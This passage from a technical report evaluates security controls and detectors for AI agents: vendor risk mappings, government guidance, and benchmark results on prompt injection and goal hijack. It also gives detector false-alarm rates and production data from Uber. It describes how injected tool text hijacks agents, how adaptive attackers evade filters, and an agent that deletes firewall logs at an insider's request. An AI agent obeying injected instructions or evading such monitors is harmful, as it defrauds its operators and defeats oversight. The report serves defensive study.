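| ASI10 Rogue agents | 5 | 1 | Kill switches and credential revocation |
| Total | 41 | 19 | |

The payments agent relies on several of the controls without a check, such as the expiry date on notes, the alert on delegated rights and the circuit breaker. A company could adopt all 41 controls on paper and get no automated result for more than half of them.

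The count of 19 includes the control that prohibits unsafe code evaluation, whose only check always fails. That check, Tool Output Validation, fails because the platform does not support adding the safeguard. LatticeFlow AI also attaches it to three other controls. Only 18 of the 41 controls therefore have a check that a customer could pass. A buyer can learn from the permanent failure that the platform lacks a feature, but the result is the same however careful the customer is.

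The 19 controls also share 14 checks. Five controls use the same human approval check, which tests whether every action the operator has designated as high-risk has an approval gate. If the accounts department forgot to designate edits to the supplier register as high-risk, the check could pass and the agent could still change a bank account without approval.

The checks also provide different kinds of evidence. Some inspect settings; for example, one looks for a list of permitted network destinations, and another for an exact version number for every installed package. Others examine the agent's instructions or confirm that the platform has a feature. LatticeFlow AI describes only one, Intended Use Evasion, as an attack on a running application. In this check, an automated adversary works through a library of attack patterns over several turns, and a judge labels each session as hijacked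 or not. Passing it provides some evidence of how the agent behaves under those attacks, which a check of its instructions cannot provide.

### What "covered" can mean

Microsoft's table marks all ten risks "Covered". In the supporting code sample for goal hijack, an agent under a read-only policy asks to delete a production database, and the policy engine blocks the request. A code comment describes this as "goal hijack prevented", but the policy has stopped only one result of a hijack. It would still allow a hijacked agent to read confidential files.

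The same policy engine has three modes. Strict mode denies actions by default, permissive mode allows them by default, and audit mode only logs them. The "Covered" label does not depend on the mode. In audit mode, the engine would log the payments agent's transfer to the attacker but would not stop it.

Other rows have similar limits. For supply-chain risk, the listed component is a specification for an AI bill of materials. This inventory would help a company find every agent that uses a compromised model, but it does not block anything until other software acts on it. For communication between agents, Microsoft lists encryption and signed messages, which protect against outsiders who read or forge messages. But if the genuine supplier checker relies on a false record, it will send a wrong answer that is still properly signed.

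Microsoft refers users to a separate document on limitations and advises them to add other layers of defence. The mapping contains no results from attack tests. "Covered" therefore means that the toolkit has a component aimed at the risk. This is useful to a developer choosing software, but it is little evidence of how often the component works.

Small vendors use different scales. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* lists six risks as covered by the company's product, one as partly covered and three as gaps. Attestix's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 (2025-2026)* rates the company's product "full" on one risk, "strong-partial" on six, "partial" on one and "record-only" on two. These ratings are also the vendors' own, but buyers can learn more from them. For instance, buyers can see from a "record-only" rating that the product documents a cascading failure without stopping it.

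A buyer cannot conclude that covering ten out of ten risks is better than covering six without a shared rule for when a risk counts as covered. The vendor chooses the scale, the rating and the evidence, and has a commercial reason to be generous. A buyer could instead ask for the setting behind each label and a test that fails when someone turns it off.

### The Five Eyes guidance

CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. The document describes five groups of risks, then recommends practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. It does not link the practices to the risk groups or to OWASP's identifiers.

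In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access, so it does both. Elsewhere, the document says that agents should have no write access to logs and that requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. Both practices would help here. The first is almost a complete configuration requirement, since a tester can check it by trying to write to the log using the agent's account.

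The agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection prove their identity, for every call between agents and services. They also recommend denying access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. Both recommendations are similarly close to testable settings. Other recommendations are much harder to test, such as the advice that operators compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. As with any rule about goals, a monitor could enforce only a proxy, for example by comparing written plans.

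The most consequential advice in the guidance is to limit how agents are used, which is a deployment decision rather than a control. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should require human approval before high-impact actions. By that standard, the payments agent should probably draft payments for a clerk to release. A table that lists controls for each of the ten risks could easily omit this option, because it is built on the assumption that the company will deploy the agent.

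The agencies recommend OWASP's and MITRE's catalogs for threat modelling, but warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS focus on language-model vulnerabilities and may miss attacks unique to agents. They give no test results for the practices they recommend. Their agreement is good evidence that experienced defenders consider the practices sensible, but it doesn't show how many attacks the practices would stop.

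### NIST's planned overlays for agents

NIST's SP 800-53 has far more controls than most systems need, so NIST groups them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay tailors a baseline to a particular technology or use. It can add or remove controls, fill in values that NIST left open, and explain how a control applies. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from a NIST draft.

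| Change | Control | Possible use for a moderate-impact payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add a control | AU-10, Non-repudiation, normally only in the high baseline | Require proof of which agent requested each payment |
| Remove a control | AC-11, Device Lock | Leave it out because the agent has no screen |
| Fill in a value | AU-11, Audit Record Retention | Keep log entries for one year |
| Specify content | AU-3(1), Additional Audit Information | Record the source of every tool argument |

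An overlay could therefore bring a general control closer to a setting than a crosswalk does. A crosswalk might only link privilege abuse to least privilege (AC-6), while an overlay could add that a credential should last no longer than ten minutes and cover a single task. Auditors who already use SP 800-53 could then check the new requirements alongside the old ones.

NIST's public project page does not yet include a draft overlay for agents. The page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases". NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025. The only draft overlay on the page is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The October update changed the project's name from COSAiS, following an executive order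 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

A company can use the existing SP 800-53 controls in the meantime, but it has to tailor them itself. A vendor that claims to comply with NIST's agent overlays should be able to name the document and version it means.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and organisations using the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

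Article 12 specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain remote biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems, the logs must provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Engineers still have to decide whether that requires logging the source of a tool argument or the notes an agent had loaded.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026 for uses that it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Microsoft's mapping, last updated in March 2026, still gives the August 2026 date.

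An agent that pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk list, so Article 12 would not apply to it. If the same company used another agent to rank job applicants, that agent would need compliant logs. A mapping from a risk to Article 12 is only a starting point, because the duty depends on what the system is for, not on which attacks could affect it.

### Scoring frameworks against a list of threats

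Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security and governance frameworks on a three-point scale for each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest, with 65.3 percent coverage. It also scored highest for the design phase, but a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office scored highest for development and operation.

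The 65.3 percent is easy to misread as the share of threats that OWASP addresses. It is probably the average score divided by the maximum of 3, which would make the average about 1.96. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33 percent. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's result would be:

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48

A result of 48 percent would fit Nguyen and colleagues' statements that they expected an average of at least 2 and that no framework reached majority coverage of any category. The weakest category, Non-Determinism, averaged 1.231 across all frameworks, which is 41 percent of the maximum score but only about 12 percent of the way from the minimum score to the maximum.

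The threat list has limits too. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter description of agent systems and used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats from it. One certified professional did the initial expert review, and the team then organised the risks into 193 main items. They deliberately looked for threats that single AI models do not face, so a framework could score badly on this list and still cover ordinary prompt injection well.

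The individual threats may be more useful than the scores. In one, an action awaiting approval runs automatically if nobody answers the request. An attacker could submit a dangerous action on a Friday with a two-hour timeout, and it would run before anyone reviewed it on Monday. This threat is more specific than most entries in a top-ten list, and it leads directly to a setting (refuse on timeout) and a test (leave a request unanswered).

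### What happened to coverage claims for ATT&CK

Conventional security products have a longer record of coverage claims. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, studied detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products. The vendors label their rules with ATT&CK techniques, and many companies use the number of techniques covered to judge a product or their own security.

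In rules collected in October 2022, the three products covered between 48 and 55 percent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, which analysts are less likely to prioritise, coverage fell to 25 or 26 percent. A buyer comparing only the total figures would not know that about half the coverage depended on those rules.

A technique counts as covered if it has at least one rule, however narrow. In one example from Virkud and colleagues, a Splunk rule labelled Remote Services matches the program RDPWInst.exe run with certain command options, but intruders can carry out that technique with many other programs. Between 10 and 13 percent of the techniques in each product had only one rule.

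Full coverage would not be a sensible goal either. All three products lacked rules for the same 53 techniques. Rules for some of these would cause too many false alarms, some techniques happen outside the computers that the products monitor, and some can't be detected without knowledge of the particular company. The same is likely true of agent risks. For example, a general product cannot tell whether a bill is false without access to the company's purchase orders.

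Virkud and colleagues also compared how vendors label the same threats. They found 37 malicious programs, vulnerabilities and attacker groups that at least two rulesets named. Vendors sometimes gave different technique labels to rules that detected overlapping behaviour, and both choices could be valid. Comparing the techniques that two products claim may therefore not show whether they detect the same attacks. Virkud and colleagues concluded that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of a product's ability to detect attacks. Discussions with one of the vendors supported this view.

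A coverage label can also stay the same while the rule behind it gets weaker. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule causes too many false alarms, maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular program or account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

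Exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the collection's only coverage for a technique as when other rules also covered it. Of the 329 techniques in the collection, 84 had exactly one rule. Nobody systematically checks the technique labels either. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a rule for failed access to Windows' service control database was mislabelled as discovery of application windows.

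Some exclusions are much easier to exploit than others. An attacker without special rights could exploit 64 percent of those based on file paths by giving a program the right name. The accounts department could make the same mistake by silencing its bank-change alert for emails that mention a merger, since any attacker can write that word. An exclusion that requires an entry in the supplier register is safer because the attacker would first have to change the register. With either exclusion, the mapping would still list an alert for goal hijack.

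Neither study examined AI agents, so their percentages do not apply to agents. The weak claims probably have causes that agent products share, because agent vendors also write their own labels and can count a risk as covered when they have only one narrow rule for it.

### What expert judgement contributes

Experts can settle some questions by reasoning about how a system works, without running many trials. If the payment service rejects every account that differs from the supplier register, a forged email alone cannot get a new account paid. An experienced reviewer can confirm this from the design and look for ways around it, such as a second payment tool. A test is still necessary to show that the company built the control as designed.

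Other claims depend on frequencies that experts can only guess, such as how often a filter catches a hidden instruction or how many false requests a tired manager approves. If a mapping lists a filter as one that "detects" goal hijack, a reader can't tell whether the detection rate is 50 percent or 99 percent. The mapping record should therefore indicate whether each relation is based on an argument about the design or on measurements.

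Expert comparison is also good at finding omissions. The AIUC-1 crosswalk identifies areas where the certification standard may need more requirements, and the missing FINOS entries give a bank four questions to ask. These findings are useful without attack data because a reader can check them by comparing the documents.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when their sources overlap. OWASP, LatticeFlow AI, Microsoft and the six agencies all favour narrow permissions and human approval for dangerous actions. But LatticeFlow AI derived its controls from OWASP's list, Microsoft organised its table around the same list, and the agencies include it in their further reading. The agencies' support still adds more than another vendor's would, because they are not selling a product and they advise against using agents for sensitive work at all.

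## Controlled tests of controls and detectors

Researchers run agents on the same tasks with and without a defence to measure how often it fails and how much ordinary work it stops. For a preventive control, they count the attacks that still succeed and the legitimate tasks the agent still completes. For a detector, they count the attacks it finds and its false alarms.

### What AgentDojo measures

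Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. In an attacked run, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instructions, and a program checks whether the attacker succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeds. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers need both figures because a defence that blocked every tool call would stop nearly all attacks but would also keep the agent from completing nearly all of its tasks.

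AgentDojo's tasks are short, mostly five turns or fewer. A payments run with 12 invoices and two checks for each would be considerably longer.

### Tool lists, provenance rules and information-flow labels

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares three preventive controls on the same agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. It tests each control on all 97 tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeats the full set five times.

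The simplest control is a tool filter. A model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task needs, and the agent can use only those.

The second uses information-flow labels. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), software attaches labels to messages, tool results and arguments, and checks them before each tool call. Nobody can trace exactly which input influenced a model's output, so the software applies the labels of what the model has read to what it proposes. The version that Palumbo and colleagues tested forbids any consequential call once the agent has untrusted text in its context.

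Their own provenance rules are narrower. They check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so an agent that has read untrusted text can still act. Every configuration in the results below also repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with AgentDojo.

| Added control | Attack success | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
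|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Information-flow labels | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The labels stopped the most attacks, but the agent then completed only a third of its ordinary work. The payments agent reads suppliers' mail in most tasks, and under the labels it would not be able to pay anyone after reading it. Provenance rules resemble the account check from the goal-hijack mapping. Compared with the tool filter, they stopped about 21 more of the 949 attacks, but the agent completed about 11 fewer of the 97 tasks. That could be a good trade for bank transfers, where a clerk can handle the refusals, but a poor one for a calendar assistant.

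AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the harmful call. If blocked attempts are counted as failed attacks, the attack success rates fall to 0.2 percent for provenance rules and 0.3 percent for labels. The remaining successes concern the text of the agent's final reply, which neither policy checked.

Another option is to isolate untrusted text, as CaMeL does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request, a second model without tools reads the untrusted text, and an interpreter checks the origin of each value before every tool call. The paper reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL lowers utility by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, so a company would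 have to measure the loss on its own agent.

These controls also make agents slower. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that existing information-flow methods can slow them substantially. In the tests by Palumbo and colleagues, runs took an average of 5.9 seconds without an added control, 7.7 with provenance rules and 10.2 with labels.

### Testing against an agent that is already hijacked

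An attack success rate reflects both the model's own resistance and the effect of the control. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist the standard attacks better. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models had an attack success rate of zero on 20 banking pairs with no defence, so a defence could not lower it. A strict list of permitted payees cut their utility from 100 to 80 percent because it refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The models still made seven calls that the attacker wanted, which the authorisation gateway blocked. Twenty pairs are too few to call the models safe, since a true success rate of up to 14 percent could easily produce no successes in 20 attempts.

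*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent. In the system, built at Google, a model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For a request to refund last week's payment, the agent would first have to list the transactions, and could then send only an amount from that list to a sender from that list. The test checks whether the policy permits any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

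On AgentDojo, these policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks, depending on the model, while a plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 percent. The gap was much wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks for this benchmark, using the same tools and data as the user's task. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the policies ruled out 65 percent of these attacks and the tool list ruled out 32 percent. A payments agent needs its payment tool, so the Toolathlon result is probably the better guide to how well a tool list could protect it.

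Utility barely changed. The agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and came within 4 percent of the unrestricted agent on Toolathlon. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time.

The 35 percent that remained on Toolathlon measures residual risk, not how many attacks would succeed. Most of those attacks depend on the content the agent reads or writes. One attacker goal in the test was to turn a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in an interview summary. A rule can specify the file's name and location, but it can't easily determine whether the summary is faithful. The payments agent faces the same problem with a false bill for an ordinary amount.

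*Bounded Agents* (2026) also simulates a compromised model by inserting the benchmark's attack call into the run. With the agent's rights limited, attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 pairs, or about 3 percent. This test is easier for the defence than a search for any attack the limits permit, because a real attacker whose first call failed could try another.

### Turning written policy into working rules

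A mapping also depends on translating prose into rules correctly. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners tested that step by having a model extract rules from written airline and retail policies. Their checking program had to repair or reject 37 percent of the airline rules and 13 percent of the retail rules because they could not work as written. In one case, the policy said to authenticate the user before any action, and the extracted rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A reviewer comparing that rule with the policy's wording might well have approved it.

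The rules that survived cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. No attacker took part in these tests, so they are evidence about an agent's own mistakes.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues compared fixed rules with *Progent* (2025), which has a model write and update a policy for each request.

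| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| Fixed rules from a written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name the recipient's account. A policy written from the request alone has nothing to compare the account with. The fixed rules allow payments only to parties that the user named or that appear in the transaction history, so they blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but also a genuine payment whose account number appeared only in the bill. *ActGov* (2026) identifies this as a hard case for policy-based defences, because legitimate work often takes its target from outside text. In the accounts department, the finance manager's phone call distinguishes a genuine new account from a false one.

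Although the attack success rate was zero, in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent diverted the injected payment to a payee already in the history, which the policy allowed.

Progent's own evaluation was more favourable. With GPT-4o and all four AgentDojo settings, Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and maintained utility. Yu and colleagues used a smaller open model and only the 16 banking tasks, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference in utility between the two defences. In both studies, the developers of the defence that performed better ran the tests.

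Progent also has a mode in which a person reviews the first policy and every later expansion of it. This mode reduced attack success to zero, and only 6 percent of policy updates in the automated tests were expansions. These results support reserving human approval for rare and important changes, but they provide little evidence of how well a tired finance manager would review requests.

### How the ADR detector works

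A detector has to recognise an attack in the records, so it depends heavily on what those records contain. The detector in *ADR*, built by researchers at Uber, MIT and Oxford, starts with a sensor on each employee's computer. Once an hour, the sensor reads the local files of coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code and reconstructs each session from four kinds of record:

- the user's prompts
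- the agent's written reasoning
- each tool call, with its arguments and result
- the MCP server settings and installed software packages

If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads the user's login keys, an analyst can tell that the action is unrelated to the request only by seeing the prompt. Because the sensor runs hourly, this detector finds attacks after they happen and cannot block them.

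Detection has two stages. GPT-4o first screens every session and passes on any that are not clearly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 then investigates those sessions, and can consult a tool's source code, a repository of attack techniques and the company's policies.

To test the system, the team built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 benign. The tasks use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls, and the malicious ones cover all 17 techniques in the repository. The team ran the system and three existing detectors on these tasks and on 93 tasks from AgentDojo.

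| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks found (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best on both sets, finding 67 percent of the attacks on ADR-Bench with no false alarms. But its developers also built that benchmark, partly from Uber's own data, and adapted the rival detectors to it. They have published the benchmark and code, so others can repeat the comparison. LlamaFirewall found 19 percent of the attacks on one set and 97 percent on the other, which shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In Progent's evaluation, three prompt-injection detectors tested on AgentDojo raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

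The team then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the first stage, a quick screen meant to pass nearly all attacks to the second stage, ADR found about 80 percent of attacks instead of 67, raised two false alarms, and cost 29 percent more. The screen had therefore been discarding some attacks. A company that can afford to investigate every session might prefer to leave it out.

Removing the repository of techniques lowered detection from 67 to 58.5 percent, a difference of about four attacks that could be due to chance. This test is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a threat catalog itself. Access to the company's policies made almost no difference, perhaps because most attacks in the benchmark were recognisable without them.

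### What the false-alarm rates mean for a company

LlamaFirewall raised 40 false alarms in 260 benign tasks, a rate of 15.4 percent. At that rate, 10,000 benign sessions would produce about 1,540 false alarms, which would take more than 250 hours to check at ten minutes each.

ADR's zero in 260 does not prove that its rate is zero. The highest false-alarm rate f that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies:

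(1 − f)²⁶⁰ = 0.05

This makes f about 1.15 percent, or 115 false alarms in 10,000 benign sessions. AgentDojo's 55 benign tasks produced three false alarms, a rate of 5.5 percent, which is another reason not to plan for zero. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 52 to 79 percent based on 28 of 42 attacks detected.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common attacks are:

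share of real alerts = dA / (dA + fB)

A is the number of malicious sessions, B is the number of benign ones, and d is the share of attacks the detector finds. The table assumes 10 malicious sessions for every 10,000 benign ones. This ratio is invented, but ADR-Bench's 14 percent attack rate would be extraordinary for a working company.

| Detector and assumed false-alarm rate | Attacks found (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
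|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, 0% | 6.7 | 0 | 100% |
| ADR, 1.15% | 6.7 | 115 | 5.5% |
| LlamaFirewall, 15.4% | 1.9 | 1,538 | 0.1% |

Even with its perfect benchmark score, ADR could therefore produce a daily queue in which about 17 of every 18 alerts are false. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of benign tasks trigger false alarms, the team would need to test about 3,000 benign tasks with no false alarms.

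Even that calculation treats a benchmark task as if it were a session, but the two differ. Each task has one label, malicious or benign, and the team used GPT-4 to generate some of the benign ones. An employee's session can mix several requests and touch a large body of code, and harmless work of this kind has set off false alarms in ADR's use at Uber. Real sessions also resemble one another, so a single new tool could trigger hundreds of false alarms in one day. The benchmark also includes every attack technique, though some hardly ever occur in practice. A company should run a new detector on its own traffic for a few weeks before deciding who will read the alerts.

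### Attackers who adapt

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works. Results from fixed sets therefore probably overstate how well a defence works. Palumbo and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attackers got past detectors and specially trained models. Baek and colleagues found that only 7 of their 22 studies tested a defence at all, and they list the shortage of adaptive testing among the main limits of the evidence.

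An attacker may get past a filter that judges text by rewording the attack. Rewording doesn't get past a rule that checks the action, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits, such as a payment to a known supplier. Tests that assume a hijacked agent, as Tiffany and colleagues do, therefore give results that stay valid longer than tests that replay past attacks.

ADR's developers try to anticipate new attacks with an automated red team, which mutates known attacks in isolated test systems and adds the successful ones to the repository. This should help more against variations on known techniques than against entirely new ones.

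### Which of the four risks have tests

| Risk | Preventive controls tested | Detectors tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack (ASI01) | Tool filters, provenance rules, labels, isolation and fixed rules on AgentDojo | ADR and others on AgentDojo | Long tasks; adaptive attackers |
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Task policies on Toolathlon; written policies for airline and retail agents | Some ADR-Bench tasks | Cumulative limits |
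| Privilege abuse (ASI03) | Approval rules in a system of five agents; limits on a compromised agent's rights | Five ADR-Bench tasks | Stolen or inherited credentials |
| Cascading failure (ASI08) | None for call budgets or circuit breakers | Four ADR-Bench tasks on overload | Nearly everything |

The evidence is strongest for goal hijack, which AgentDojo was designed to test. For tool misuse, the tests cover single harmful calls and forbidden sequences, but none has a separate result for a limit on total spending. The payments agent's weekly limit for each supplier is therefore based on arithmetic and the company's own tests.

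Palumbo and colleagues tested a control for privilege abuse on a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Their rule required fresh approval each time an agent session queried US drug-label data. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and every answer was still correct. Enforcement increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds. The agents had skipped the approval step without any attacker, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone stole an approved agent's credential.

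Detection looks weak for permission abuse. ADR found only one of the five such attacks in its benchmark, its worst result for any group. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 62 percent. A low rate would make sense, though, because an agent that misuses permissions it was granted leaves records much like those of ordinary work. Until better tests exist, a company has more reason to rely on narrow credentials than on alerts.

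Hardly any tests cover cascading failure. Ten of the 11 benchmarks that Baek and colleagues reviewed use single agents, and only 6 of their 22 studies examine several agents together. One of the six puts faulty agents into five multi-agent frameworks, tracks how reasoning errors spread and tests a defence. Progent's evaluation includes a coordinator with six specialist agents, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers isolation for injected text that passes from one agent to another. Both address an attacker's instructions rather than an ordinary fault that multiplies. ADR detected all four attacks in its operational-impact group, which covers exhausted resources and overloaded models, but an alert after the fact would not have stopped the 121 agent runs in the earlier example.

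Researchers could run a useful experiment on cascades without an attacker or a new benchmark. They could give one agent a wrong record or a slow database, run the same tasks with and without the shared budget and circuit breaker, and count how many agents and payments the fault reached. They would also have to count the legitimate payments that the controls held back, because operators would soon switch off a breaker that opened on every busy payday.

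## Evidence from deployed agents and incidents

The number of attacks in a benchmark is a design choice, so the results cannot show which risks companies' agents run into. Production records and incident reports are better evidence of those risks. They also show how long a company takes to notice a problem, which depends on its staff as much as on its software.

### Ten months of alerts at Uber

Uber ran the ADR detector on employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. The deployment grew to over 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day, according to *ADR*. Analysts reviewed and labeled each session that the software flagged.

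| Analysts' label | Share of alerts | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 34% | A password or other credential had left the company's network |
| Real but harmless | 17% | Uber's own security testers were at work |
| False alarm | 49% | An ordinary session was complex, such as analysis of a large codebase |

About a third of the alerts from Uber's detector were real, compared with one in 18 in the earlier calculation for a detector with a 1.15 percent false-alarm rate. That calculation counted only attacks, while Uber's detector found hundreds of exposed credentials of 26 kinds that had left the network by accident, so there may have been no attacker. An exposed credential makes privilege abuse (ASI03) easier, but the exposure alone does not mean an agent has misused its rights.

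*ADR* describes most other kinds of attack as "exceedingly rare" in production. Attackers may rarely have tried them, or the detector may have missed them. *ADR* gives no estimate of missed attacks at Uber, and the detector did worst on permission abuse in its benchmark. Credentials are easier to find because they have a recognisable form. Uber's experience is therefore good evidence that telemetry catches exposed credentials, but much weaker evidence that it catches goal hijack or tool misuse. The detector caught two staged attacks, one from an internal exercise and one modelled on a published prompt-injection attack, and the records were detailed enough to trace several stages of each.

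Detection alone did not stop credential leaks, because analysts received more alerts than they could review and the credential had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber added a hook to the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code that scans each prompt before it leaves the computer and can block it. The hook uses text patterns and a measure of randomness, without a language model. It flagged 212 items across hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 of them were real credentials, which implies roughly one for every 1,000 to 4,500 sessions. *ADR* does not report how many credentials the hook missed.

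The accounts department could use the same check on messages from the payments agent to the invoice checker, because a bank credential also has a fixed format. The check would stop the first event in the privilege-abuse chain, where the payments agent passes on its credential, but it would do little against a forged invoice, which has no fixed pattern to match.

Uber keeps the records for 13 months, longer than the 120 days the payments agent needs. Only security staff can read them, and software removes secrets from the stored text where possible. However, the evidence comes from one company, whose own engineers helped build the detector. It also comes from coding tools on laptops, and a payments agent on a server would need a different sensor.

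### Whether agents leave enough evidence

An agent's design also determines how much an investigator could learn from its records. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a bill of materials that lists an agent's parts and its authority: what it can access, remember, change and delegate, and what evidence it leaves. They filled in this document for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, Cline and CrewAI. Without attacking the agents, they then used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether the document contained the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk.

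The auditability score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines logging, tamper protection, retention, control over prompt changes, records of origin, and hashes of tool descriptions. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that retrieve documents 21.0. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, so the low scores are not limited to agents that can do little harm.

The scores describe what each project declares, which may differ from what a company records after installing it. Uber's sensor, for example, reconstructs whole sessions from local files that Cline writes. Dutta and Moharir also tested their separate risk score against a second formula. The two formulas ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. But they gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46 percent of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

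The project also includes an automatic control mapper, which reads the declared fields and applies fixed rules.

| What the document declares | Controls that the mapper names |
|---|---|
| High autonomy and powerful tools | Least privilege, human approval, emergency stop, tamper-resistant logs |
| Persistent memory of sensitive data | Retention limits, retrieval logs, redaction, access control |
| Communication with outsiders | Approval before sending, list of permitted domains |

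Every kind of risk that the scoring software found led to at least one kind of control. This coverage is minimal because the controls are not yet settings. Two reviewers with the same document get the same list, and they can rerun the rules whenever the agent changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the documents, such as adding a tool or disabling logs, and their comparison software identified all of them. But every change was in a field that the software compares, and it would miss an undeclared permission.

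### What OWASP's counts can show

OWASP's 2025 report on the state of agent security listed plausible threats. The 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, cites disclosed vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The projects with the most security advisories were the workflow platform n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11).

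An advisory is a public notice of a vulnerability, so these figures do not count attacks. A project can have many because its code is weak, because many researchers examine it, or because its maintainers publish every flaw they fix. A project with none may simply not publish any. The sample also leans towards coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. A buyer could use the counts to decide which software needs frequent updates, but not to rank products by safety.

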